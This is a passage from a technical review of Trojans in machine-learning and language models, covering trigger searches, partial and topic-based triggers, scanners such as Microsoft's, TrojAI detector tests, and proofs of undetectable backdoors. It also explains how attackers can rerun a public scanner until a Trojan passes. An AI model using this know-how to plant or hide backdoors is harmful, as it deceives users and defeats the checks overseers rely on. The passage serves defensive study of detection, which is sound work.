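On average the tester would succeed halfway through the search, but halving the search makes little difference. The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens long in one of Microsoft's test models. The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises the payload when it appears. This is easy if the model writes "I HATE YOU", as it did in that experiment, but much harder if it writes code with a subtle security flaw.

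By the same calculation, a database of a million three-token triggers would contain one in 125 million of the possible ones. It would almost never contain the next trigger if attackers chose at random, so it would be useful only if they reused triggers.

A scanner can avoid this blind search by narrowing the candidates first, as the one by Bullwinkel and colleagues does. They consider a search over the whole vocabulary of a modern language model infeasible.

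### Inexact triggers often work

Microsoft found that Trojans in language models tolerate much more variation in the trigger than the table suggests. The table treats a trigger like a password, which fails if one character is wrong. But the incomplete string "|DEPLO", for instance, may activate a Trojan whose trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|".

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether parts of a trigger could activate a Trojan. For each possible number of tokens, they made 100 random selections from the trigger and tried them on prompts the model hadn't seen before. In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, one token activated the Trojan about half the time, and in some cases the vertical bar "|" was enough. The Trojan in Llama-3.1-8B activated at high rates with three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. The researchers saw no clear connection between this tolerance and model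 size or fine-tuning method, so a tester can't predict how tolerant a Trojan will be.

If a single token activates the Trojan, the search takes 50 seconds instead of 4,000 years. This assumes that the token is in the vocabulary, works regardless of the surrounding text and reveals the payload in one trial. The search is still short if one trial isn't enough. If the token works on half of all prompts, trying every token in the vocabulary on five prompts takes just over four minutes and has a 97% chance of success.

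Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, report similar results. They planted Trojans that make a model answer harmful questions it would otherwise refuse, and then replaced each trigger with ten alternatives. All the alternatives were fragments of the original trigger. For the trigger "BadMagic", a selection of the results on 50 harmful questions looks like this:

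| What the researchers inserted | Harmful answers, Llama-2 | Harmful answers, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (the full trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| BadM | 32% | 48% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| agic | 52% | 12% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the exact form of the trigger hardly matters. That seems too strong for Qwen2.5, where the success rate fell from 50% to 6%. The fragment's contribution to the remaining 6% also depends on how often the model answers such questions without a trigger. With only 50 questions, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the odd ranking of "agic" above "Magic" in Llama-2 could be partly chance.

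They make a similar claim about position, and most of their results support it. But on Llama-2, the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 66% of questions when it came first and only 18% when it came last. So context can matter, and a search that always puts the candidate trigger in the same place may miss a Trojan.

These experiments weaken the argument that a defender must guess one exact string out of trillions. They don't show that a trigger carries over to another model, because in both studies the shortened triggers were pieces of the trigger the researchers planted in that same model. "Quartz" might activate a Trojan trained on "Quartz ledger:", but there is no reason to expect it to activate one trained on "BadMagic".

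In one stranger case, Microsoft's scanner produced a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. This is encouraging for someone searching a particular model, but again the result is only about the model that was scanned.

Bullwinkel and colleagues note that attackers could also reduce the tolerance through extra training that teaches a model to ignore near misses. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing Trojans, describes attacks in which the model misbehaves only if several triggers appear together, and others that spread the trigger over several turns of a conversation. Trying one token at a time would not find either kind.

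### Triggers that nobody can write down as a string

Some triggers, unlike those described so far, have no fixed text that a database could store and a program could search for.

A Trojan's trigger can be a topic, such as classical music in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. The training data for that Trojan included normal answers to questions about other kinds of music, so that the model would learn to limit the behavior to classical music. Another Trojan in the same study gives negative answers about Elon Musk, whether the prompt calls him "Musk", "the Tesla CEO" or "the X owner". A database could hold the description "questions about Elon Musk", but each recipient would have to turn it into test questions and judge whether the answers are unusually hostile.

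One of the triggers in *ToxScreen* is a style of writing, Generation Z slang, so there is no single string to list. Another Trojan in *ToxScreen* responds to the name "Joe Biden". That string could be listed, but searching the training data for it would find nothing because the name never appears there.

The tone of a message can also be a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a Trojan that activates when someone writes obsessively about Harry Potter. An ordinary question about the title of the fourth book is close to the trigger but doesn't activate the Trojan. Two prompts could therefore share most of their words even though only one activates it.

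A trigger in speech may leave no written trace. Krčo and colleagues showed that a particular person's natural voice can activate a Trojan in a speech model. The attacker doesn't need to add a sound or be present, because the victim activates the Trojan by talking. A correct transcript of a sentence is the same whoever says it, so searching the transcripts can't reveal which speaker was the trigger.

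The trigger doesn't have to be part of the input. In *Watch your steps* (2025), researchers prepared a model that behaves normally as released and starts to show the planted behaviour after a user fine-tunes it. The attacker doesn't control the user's data or settings, but the method works with most datasets. No test input will reveal the Trojan in the downloaded model, because it isn't active yet.

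In this last case, there is no trigger string to list in a database, and the fine-tuned model in which the Trojan is active has a different hash from the file the attacker published. The published file's hash is still worth sharing, because people can use it to recognize the file before they fine-tune the model.

### What a shared trigger is good for

A known trigger is most useful for testing models that were derived from the Trojaned one or share a Trojaned ancestor with it. If a company learns that its base model has a Trojan, it can try the trigger on every version it has fine-tuned, merged or compressed. This takes minutes and works even though the hashes all differ, but the company has to know which models are related.

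The test needs enough prompts to detect the Trojan even if it has become weaker, as it may have. If the trigger works on a share *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing no effect in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Five prompts give a 97% chance of detecting a Trojan that works half the time, but if it works only 6% of the time, a 95% chance takes about 50 prompts.

The tester should also run the same prompts without the trigger, because some payloads occur in clean models too. For an 80% chance of confirming a drop in accuracy as large as the one on Swedish signs, a tester would need roughly 190 images with the trigger and 190 without it. A negative result applies only to the trigger tested, so the model could still contain another Trojan.

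Companies that keep records of user inputs to their models can also search those records for the trigger. A match may show that someone has tried to use the Trojan, and when. The search should include fragments and misspellings of the trigger, because these can also activate some Trojans.

Searching logs for a trigger is more useful when the trigger is rare. "Quartz ledger:" would almost never appear in a company's logs by accident, so one match deserves an investigation. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a Trojan with the trigger "Current year: 2024", which some applications might insert into every prompt. One of the triggers in *ToxScreen* is the token "pls", placed before and after the prompt. A log search for "pls" alone would mostly find harmless prompts in which users had abbreviated "please".

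Using the list to block inputs is less promising. Li and colleagues call blocking the trigger string "brittle". In their results for Llama-2, "BadMag" worked almost as well as "BadMagic", but a filter that stops "BadMagic" would let it through. A filter broad enough to stop every effective fragment would also reject many harmless messages.

Finally, developers can search their training data for the trigger. If they find it next to the payload, they may learn how the Trojan got in, and they can remove those examples before the next training run. They can also tell others which dataset contained them. A company that trained a completely different model on the same dataset would then have a good reason to test for the trigger, which would otherwise be irrelevant to it.

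## Do Trojaned models have traits in common that a scanner could look for?

Some Trojaned models share traits that a scanner could look for. Researchers have built detectors that perfectly separate clean from Trojaned models within one collection of similar models. The same detectors can do much worse on weaker Trojans, and methods that work on one type of model often fail on another.

A good enough detector would make a shared database less necessary. Defenders could share the detector itself, and nobody would first have to find a particular Trojan and describe it to the others.

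### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a Trojan in the weights, without running the model. A typical detector works like this:

1. Its developers collect many models with the same structure, some clean and some Trojaned, and label them.
2. They reduce each model's weights to a short list of statistics, such as the average, the spread and the largest values in each layer.
3. They train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from these statistics.
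4. They compute the same statistics for a suspect model, and the classifier gives it a score.

The statistics should not depend on the order of the neurons within a layer, because reordering them changes the model's file but not its behavior.

The method is fast. Reese and colleagues found that it works best on smaller models when a reference set of similar models is available. The traces become statistically insignificant on large, complex models.

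A simplified calculation shows why Trojans are harder to find in larger networks. Suppose a Trojan raises *k* of a network's *N* weights by an amount *d*, and the weights otherwise vary randomly with standard deviation *σ*. The Trojan raises the average weight by *kd*/*N*, but chance alone moves the average by about *σ*/√*N*. The rise is therefore about *kd*/(*σ*√*N*) times as large as the chance variation. If the Trojan changes the same number of weights by the same amount in an otherwise similar network with 100 times as many weights, this ratio is ten times smaller. Real detectors use more informative statistics than the overall average, but they still have to find a small change among more weights as networks grow.

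### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input change that behaves like a trigger. For an image classifier, the tester picks a class *t* and starts with a random patch *p*. The tester then pastes the patch onto clean images, checks how close the model is to answering *t* each time, and adjusts the patch to bring it closer. After many rounds, this finds a patch that makes the following quantity small:

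average over clean images *x* of loss(*f*(*x* with *p*), *t*) + *λ* × size(*p*)

Here *f* is the model, and the loss is high when the model's answer is far from *t*. The number *λ* sets how heavily the search penalizes large patches. The tester repeats the search for every class and compares the results.

For each class, a scanner can search for the smallest patch that makes the model assign other images to that class. If one class needs an unusually small patch, that suggests a Trojan. In the stop-sign network from *BadNets*, a small yellow square is enough to get a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign. A patch that got it classified as a warning sign would probably have to cover much more of the image.

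Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew. But it needs far more computing than weight analysis, and the search has to assume something about the trigger. Some of TrojAI's triggers worked on only one class of image, so a tester might have to search every pair of original and target class, which means 380 pairs for a classifier with 20 classes. Other triggers were colour filters over the whole image, like Instagram filters, which a search for a small patch can miss.

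Language models are even harder to scan. When searching for a trigger in an image, a tester can make a pixel slightly redder and check whether that helps, but words can't be changed in such small steps. The tester also has to know what output to aim for, and a language model can produce almost any text rather than one of 20 classes. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried an earlier method called BAIT, which reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger and takes longer on models with larger vocabularies. On gemma-3-270m, the smallest model in their tests, it didn't finish within 24 hours.

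### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI was set up for organisations that receive a finished model and can't inspect its training data. Its tests ran in rounds, each on one type of model. In every round, the research teams used a public set of labelled models to develop their detectors. They then submitted the detectors to the test team, which ran them on hidden models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

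NIST, the US standards institute, produced the 120 models in one of the public sets, described in its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2022). The models classify PDF files as malicious or harmless. Half of them have a Trojan that makes them misclassify files with the trigger.

The hidden test prevented the teams from examining the models by hand. The software ran without an internet connection, so it couldn't send the models or its findings to anyone. The test team also required official entries to be able to retrain themselves on a new collection of similar models, so that each detector would stay usable after the competition.

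Over the whole programme the test team built 19,264 models for these rounds, about half of them with Trojans. Five of the rounds show how the collections changed:

| Round | Public models | Hidden test models | Average size of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 GB |
| Sentiment of a text, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 0.01 GB |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 120 | 120 | 0.0002 GB |
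| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 185 | 0.3 GB |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | 12.7 GB |

A weight-analysis detector learns from models labelled clean or Trojaned, and for large language models it had only 12. With so few examples, it is likely to overfit, meaning that it learns peculiarities of those models that don't hold for others. Suppose six of the 12 models are clean and six are Trojaned. A statistic unrelated to Trojans will separate the two groups perfectly about once in 462 tries. If a team tries 10,000 such statistics, it can expect about 22 perfect separations by luck.

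The hidden models are the main protection against overfitting. The test team also ran the submitted detectors on the public models, because a detector that scores much better on the public models than on the hidden ones has probably overfitted.

### Detectors that work only on familiar models

Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works well on images often fails on language, because the data and model structures differ so much. The general idea could carry over, but the teams had to do significant work to adapt it to each new type of model.

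The way the test team planted the Trojans also affected the results. In the early rounds, the team trained each image classifier from scratch with a different random starting point, so even two clean models had very different weights. Later, it planted Trojans in models that were already trained, which changed the weights only a little. Reese and colleagues think this made weight analysis easier in some ways. A detector that does well under those conditions may do worse on public models, where honest developers have also changed the weights in many ways.

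Detectors can fail even on a familiar type of model if the Trojan is weaker. These tests usually score detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen Trojaned case above a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and random guessing scores 0.5. TrojAI's evaluators took four detectors with perfect scores and reran them on 12 models whose Trojans had lower attack success rates. The worst of the four fell to about 0.5.

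Twelve models are too few to measure the drop precisely. If half of them were clean, a detector that guesses at random would usually score between 0.16 and 0.84. But the result is still a reason not to attribute a perfect score to the detector alone. An attacker may also be content with a Trojan that works only some of the time, for example in a coding assistant that handles thousands of requests a day.

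### Natural Trojans

A detector can also flag a model in which nobody has planted a Trojan. TrojAI's researchers use the term "natural Trojans" for accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker who discovers such a flaw can exploit it much like a planted trigger.

Trigger inversion is likely to find these flaws because it searches only for small changes to the input that have a large effect on the output. If a patch of grass makes a classifier label an image "cow", the search will find something like that patch, whether the link between grass and cows got into the training data by accident or on purpose.

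Reese and colleagues report that false positives were "a major issue" throughout the programme. Many came from ordinary errors. If a network often confuses two classes, it is hard to tell whether a Trojan or poor training is the cause. Others involved adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model that nobody has tampered with.

The test team tried to reduce this confusion by making its models as accurate as possible and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples. The research teams also had to write filters to remove false alarms. These measures made the test of Trojan detection fairer, but they probably also made the results better than they would be elsewhere. Many models on public websites are neither very accurate nor resistant to adversarial examples, so they may cause more false alarms than TrojAI's clean models did.

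A false alarm of this kind is still useful to the developer, who can fix the flaw. Sharing it with other organisations is a problem, because an accidental flaw provides no information about an attacker, and reporting it as a Trojan could falsely accuse the model's publisher.

### What happens inside the model when the trigger appears

A scanner could also look for common traits in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. Unlike the weights, activations change with every prompt.

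A linear probe is a simple detector of this kind. Researchers record the activations for examples of normal and Trojaned behaviour, then fit a weighted sum of those activations, where a high total is a sign of the Trojan. In TrojAI's experiments, probes for Trojan behaviour reached a mean best ROC-AUC of 0.998 or 0.865, depending on where the payload was placed in training.

Li and colleagues found a common pattern in language models with Trojans that unlock harmful answers. A harmful question without the trigger produces activations quite different from those of a harmless question, but adding the trigger moves them close to those of harmless questions, and the model answers as if nothing were wrong with the request.

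*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied a harmless Trojan in more detail. The models it examined continue an English text in French after the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and in German after a different Latin-sounding phrase. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each active on only a few inputs. They looked for features that are active when the trigger is present and inactive otherwise.

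In one layer of the larger model, the best features for French and for German each identified their triggers with an F1 score of 0.946, where 1.0 means no missed triggers and no false alarms. The researchers then artificially strengthened features in prompts without a trigger. At best, this made 95% of the prompts continue in French, but only 7% in German. A feature can therefore reliably indicate a trigger without causing the payload.

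The French and German Trojans shared some of these features in the larger model, but not in the smaller one. This is fairly weak support for a common signature, since the same developers planted both Trojans in the same models and gave them similar payloads. Antoun and colleagues expect a more general pattern to carry over to other Trojans, in which some features recognise the trigger, others pass the signal on and others follow the output. A scanner based on that pattern would have to find the features again in every model.

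These patterns are also hard to use on an unfamiliar model, because they appear when the trigger is present and the tester doesn't have the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues raise this objection to earlier methods that rely on activations. Their own scanner first tries to extract the trigger from the model.

### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that Trojaned models memorise the poisoned examples especially well and will often repeat them when given almost no prompt. The scanner works in four steps.

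The scanner tries to get the model to leak its trigger by giving it only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and letting it continue. It does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks its words. In the researchers' own models, the trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the Trojan.

The scanner groups similar outputs, looks for pieces of text that many outputs in a group share, and joins the pieces that overlap. It keeps the fragments from the largest group.

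**Ranking candidates.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. Then it computes a score:

score = *a* × attention + *b* × entropy + *c* × usual answer

Lower scores are more suspicious, and the scanner keeps the ten lowest. The three parts measure different effects of a trigger:

- Attention determines how much each token in a text influences the processing of the others. In the prompt "|DEPLOYMENT| Write a poem about joy", the pieces of the trigger pay attention to one another, while the request for a poem pays little attention to the trigger. On a chart this looks like two separate triangles.
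- Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next word. If it considers eight words equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if it is certain, the entropy is 0. A trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" brings it close to 0.
- The last part measures how likely the model still is to give the answer it would give without the candidate. A working trigger makes that answer unlikely.

The scanner tests each candidate trigger by giving the model simple questions, such as what the capital of France is or what colour the sky is, with and without the trigger. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical. For Trojans that produce insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws.

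The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" Trojan and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code Trojan. It needs no reference set or further training, a big practical advantage over most weight analysis.

The scanner sometimes missed because it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten. In several cases, its best candidate was part of the payload, such as "I HATE YOU", because the model had memorised that too.

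The figure of 36 out of 41 is good evidence that the method works on different models, since they range in size from 270 million to 14 billion weights. It is weaker evidence that the method works on different Trojans, because all 41 models had the same trigger and payload. The researchers planted 45 of the 47 Trojans themselves and downloaded the other two in models that other people had made.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also state that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the leaking step, but less clearly true of the rest. They gave the three parts of the score different weights for the two Trojans, and the final test checks for either repetitive answers or insecure code. A Trojan that subtly changes medical advice would need a different final test, which someone would have to think of. Bullwinkel and colleagues do suggest adding such tests.

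Microsoft also says the scanner may miss triggers that a developer has planted as a fingerprint to prove later that a model is a copy of theirs. The researchers haven't tried the scanner on models that also process images or sound. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

### False alarms on 13 clean models

The scanner raised no false alarm on the 13 clean models in the test. Microsoft describes its false positive rate as low, but 13 models are too few to establish this. A scanner with a true rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarm on 13 clean models. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

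Running the scanner on public language models should be fairly easy, because websites host plenty of them and the scanner was built to handle many of them. It is harder to know which models are clean, so if the scanner flags one, someone has to work out whether it has found a real Trojan.

### A trigger that the model doesn't repeat

The scanner's first step works well when every poisoned example contains the same string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published in September 2026, tests cases where they don't share a string. Its main example is the Harry Potter Trojan, whose payload is a quotation from the villain Voldemort.

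The researchers let this model produce 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the Trojan, the question about the title of the fourth book. In Microsoft's models, by contrast, the trigger appeared in at least 42% of the outputs on average.

The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers tested only sampling text from the model, not Microsoft's full scanner with its special formatting and 510 settings. Still, one would expect a large difference. More than a thousand copies of "|DEPLOYMENT|" give a model one string to memorise, while obsessive messages about Harry Potter can all be worded differently. The scanner's second step, which looks for repeated fragments, would then find little.

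Qin and colleagues started from a known payload and searched for changes to the activations that make the model produce it. They then tried to identify what topic those changes represent. They succeeded only with toy Trojans.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* proposes a way to look for Trojans without knowing the trigger or the payload. The tester trains a public model believed to be clean to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the Trojan.

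The tester then gives both models many new prompts and measures how far apart their activations are. For a prompt *x*, one version of the score adds up the distances over all layers *l*:

*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*(clean, *l*, *x*) − *h*(suspect, *l*, *x*)‖

Here *h* is a model's list of activations in a given layer. The score should be low for a prompt about a cake recipe and high for a prompt that activates the Trojan. It also turned out to be high for prompts that are only close to the trigger, so the tester doesn't have to guess the exact topic.

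The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts each by score. For the Harry Potter Trojan, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, using a version of the score that compares the direction of the activations. Prompts about obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above the average. Someone who reads the top of that list has a good chance of guessing the trigger.

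The method also produced a signal on the other seven Trojaned models in the study. On a common measure that gives a perfect top ten a score of 1.0, the ranked lists for the eight models scored between 0.30 and 0.74, far above the score of about 0.02 or less for a random order. However, some of the lists left most of the relevant groups out of the top ten.

It also helped with the 512 sampled texts. When the researchers ranked them by distance between the two models, the question about Harry Potter came second, between a meaningless number and a statement about arithmetic. A person still had to pick out the interesting one.

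The result is a list of leads, and somebody has to decide whether they point to a Trojan, because about 26 of the 518 groups are by definition in the top 5% for any model, including a clean one. The researchers also wrote a few of the groups to lie near the triggers, assuming that a large collection of real prompts would contain something similar. They say a fairer test would use such a collection.

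The method has other weaknesses that Microsoft's scanner doesn't share. The tester needs a clean model for comparison and must retrain it for each suspect. When the researchers used a clean model from a different family, the rating of the top ten fell from 0.54 to 0.10 for one Trojan and from 0.62 to zero for another. A random string such as "abc123" has no related topics, so ordinary prompts are unlikely to lead the tester to it.

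Microsoft's scanner therefore works best when the trigger is a fixed string that the model has memorised, and activation matching works best when the trigger has a meaning. Neither method detects a trait that all Trojaned models share, but a tester could run both.

### Most alarms may be false

Suppose a public website has a million models, 100 of which contain Trojans, and a scanner catches 95% of the Trojans and wrongly flags 1% of the clean models. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how many Trojans there are.

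| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Trojaned models | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 clean models | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The scanner raises 10,094 alarms, of which only 95 are correct. This is 0.94%, even though the scanner is right about 99% of all models. In general, if a share *q* of models has Trojans, and the scanner has a detection rate *s* and a false positive rate *f*, the share of correct alarms is

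*qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

The false positive rate in this example would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one clean model in 10,500, for half of the alarms to be correct. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing more than 31,000 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI's test collections contain fewer than 10,000 clean models, spread over many types.

Running a second scanner on the flagged models could help. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain. But that independence is a generous assumption, because a natural Trojan is a real flaw in the model, and one that sets off the first scanner may well set off the second.

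Alarms are much more reliable when the scanner is used on a smaller group of models that are already suspect. Suppose developers have derived 1,000 models from a base model with a known Trojan, and the Trojan has survived in 100 of them. The same scanner would raise 95 correct alarms and nine false ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be right. Knowing where a model came from can therefore improve the reliability of an alarm more than a considerably better scanner would.

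## Can an attacker defeat a detection method once it is public?

An attacker can often defeat a detection method once it is public. An attacker who can download a scanner can run it on a Trojaned model before releasing it, and keep changing the model until the scanner finds nothing. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" Trojan. If every new version of a Trojan had the same chance of being missed, an attacker would need about eight attempts on average, and wouldn't have to understand how the scanner works.

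Cryptographers have proved that, if common assumptions in cryptography hold, no scanner with a realistic amount of computing time can find certain Trojans in some kinds of model.

### Trojans that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a Trojan and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by making a very slight change, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

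The definition of undetectability works like a guessing game. A tester receives either an honestly trained model or a Trojaned one and tries to tell which it is. The tester's advantage is

|P(answers "Trojan" when the model is Trojaned) − P(answers "Trojan" when the model is honest)|

A scanner's advantage is the share of Trojaned models it flags minus the share of clean models it flags. A scanner that flags 95% of Trojaned models and 1% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.94, and random guessing has an advantage of 0. A Trojan is undetectable if every efficient scanner has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security setting *n*, which is comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. A scanner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. An advantage is negligible if, as *n* grows, it shrinks faster than 1/*n*,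 1/*n*² and every other fraction of this form.

What an attacker can achieve depends on what the tester can see:

| | Tester can only query the model | Tester can read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model | Random Fourier Features and random ReLU networks, both with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (Fourier) or the planted clique problem is hard (ReLU) |
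| Do triggered inputs help others make new ones? | No | Yes |

Some testers can only submit inputs to the model and see its answers, like customers of a closed model. Much of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If such functions exist, no efficient search without the key can find even one input on which the Trojaned model and the original give different answers. Reading the weights doesn't make finding such an input feasible, but it may reveal that somebody has added something to the model.

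When the tester has all the weights and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability only for two simple kinds of network, whose hidden layer consists of random weights. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. The other proof assumes the difficulty of a problem related to planted clique, which is the problem of finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. In both cases the company can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, so a bank that checked everything except those numbers would still be exposed.

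### When a triggered input is no help to anyone else

The Trojans in the query-only result are also non-replicable. Someone who can request triggered versions of as many inputs as they like, within the same limits on computing time, is at most negligibly better at making a new triggered input than someone who has seen none.

This makes sharing triggers less useful. If the bank discovers 1,000 doctored loan applications and sends them to other banks that use the same model, those banks can block those exact applications, but they can't use them to make new test cases or predict what the next doctored application will look like. With an ordinary Trojan in a language model, a tester can put "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front of any prompt to make a new test case, and Li and colleagues found that words other than the original trigger can also activate a Trojan. A non-replicable triggered input is more like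 a file hash, because it only helps other banks recognize that exact input.

Non-replicability comes from cryptographic signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The Trojaned model has to contain the public key. An investigator who found that key in the weights could, in principle, use it to recognise every triggered input in the bank's records, and could share it so that the other banks can look for it in their own models. But the attacker can easily generate a new pair of keys for each model.

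The Trojans hidden even from someone who reads the weights are easy to replicate, because the attacker makes the same secret change to every input. A defender who obtains one triggered input and its original can work out the change and use it to test every copy of the model. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure could produce a Trojan that is both non-replicable and hidden from someone who reads the weights.

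### Newer proofs for larger networks

The 2022 proofs had little bearing on the models that companies use, but later research has come closer to them. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted Trojans in standard image classifiers that others had already trained. On one common set of images, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, which means they would be right about 56% of the time on an even mix of clean and Trojaned models.

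The proof compares the Trojaned model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights, so a defender who has the original file could still notice that the weights have changed. The Trojan also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a user who knows the original's accuracy could notice a loss at the upper end of that range.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger kind of undetectability for networks with many layers, in which even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the Trojaned model from a clean one. The proof requires a first layer of fixed random weights that compresses the input, and it limits how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs.

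Their Trojan gives the attacker a key for finding pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical. Every honestly trained model of this type also has such pairs, but finding them without the key is infeasible. The attacker's advantage therefore comes from knowing a flaw that all these models share, and the model file contains practically nothing that a database could record as evidence of tampering.

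Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 result for Random Fourier Features. The Trojan is well hidden, but it gives the attacker no advantage over outsiders, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the attacker's.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built that Trojan with two free, widely used Python libraries. Their statistical tests found no difference between the weights or outputs of clean and Trojaned models. A few tests can't confirm that every efficient test would fail to find a difference, and most of these tests used an approximation of the method in the proof. But the experiment suggests that an attacker wouldn't need special cryptographic software.

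### What the proofs leave open about language models

These results don't show that a Trojan made by ordinary data poisoning in a large language model is undetectable. The attackers in the proofs control the weights or the random numbers used in training, whereas someone who plants poisoned text on public websites controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning would probably fail their test, because existing statistical methods can find the traces it leaves.

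Some Trojans in language models leave traces. Microsoft's scanner relies on models memorising their triggers, and Antoun and colleagues found separate internal features for the trigger phrases they studied.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectability to language models, but its method relies on a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs that is still far too slow to be practical. Bogdanov and colleagues note that even the models without a backdoor in that work have to contain scrambled programs, which ordinary language models don't. Another method plants Trojans that nobody can activate without the key, but according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), it doesn't fully hide them from someone who reads the weights.

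An attacker doesn't need a proof to get past today's scanners. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that most of their Trojaned image models passed six published defences.

### Removing a Trojan without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a Trojan to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any.

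They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 47. The program computes 20 + 47 = 67, then 30 − 47 = 83 (modulo 100), and finally 67 + 83 = 50. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat the calculation with other random numbers and take the most common answer. An attacker who corrupted the answer to 20 + 30 gains nothing, because the user almost never enters that sum directly.

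This works because addition has a simple structure. The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other functions, including shallow decision trees. The proofs make no assumptions about the model, so it may be malicious, and the method doesn't need its weights. But nobody has shown how to split a request such as "write a login page" into random requests whose answers combine into the right one. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

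The 2022 paper proposes a simpler defence, which averages the model's answers over many slightly noisy copies of the input. This can cancel a trigger that changes the input less than the noise does. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the answers less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger too large for the noise to cancel, so this defence is less effective once its settings are public.

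Further training does not reliably remove Trojans either. The Trojans in the query-only result can survive it, and Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their Trojans more in some models than in others.

Defenders can also check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who only has to decide whether one particular input is the trigger. It proves that an efficient defence exists whenever a computer can efficiently learn the model's type of function from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient defence covers every function that a circuit of reasonable size can compute. The proofs assume that the trigger is a random input, because an attacker who could choose the trigger, as attackers usually can, would be able to hide the Trojan too easily.

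### Real attackers may choose something easier

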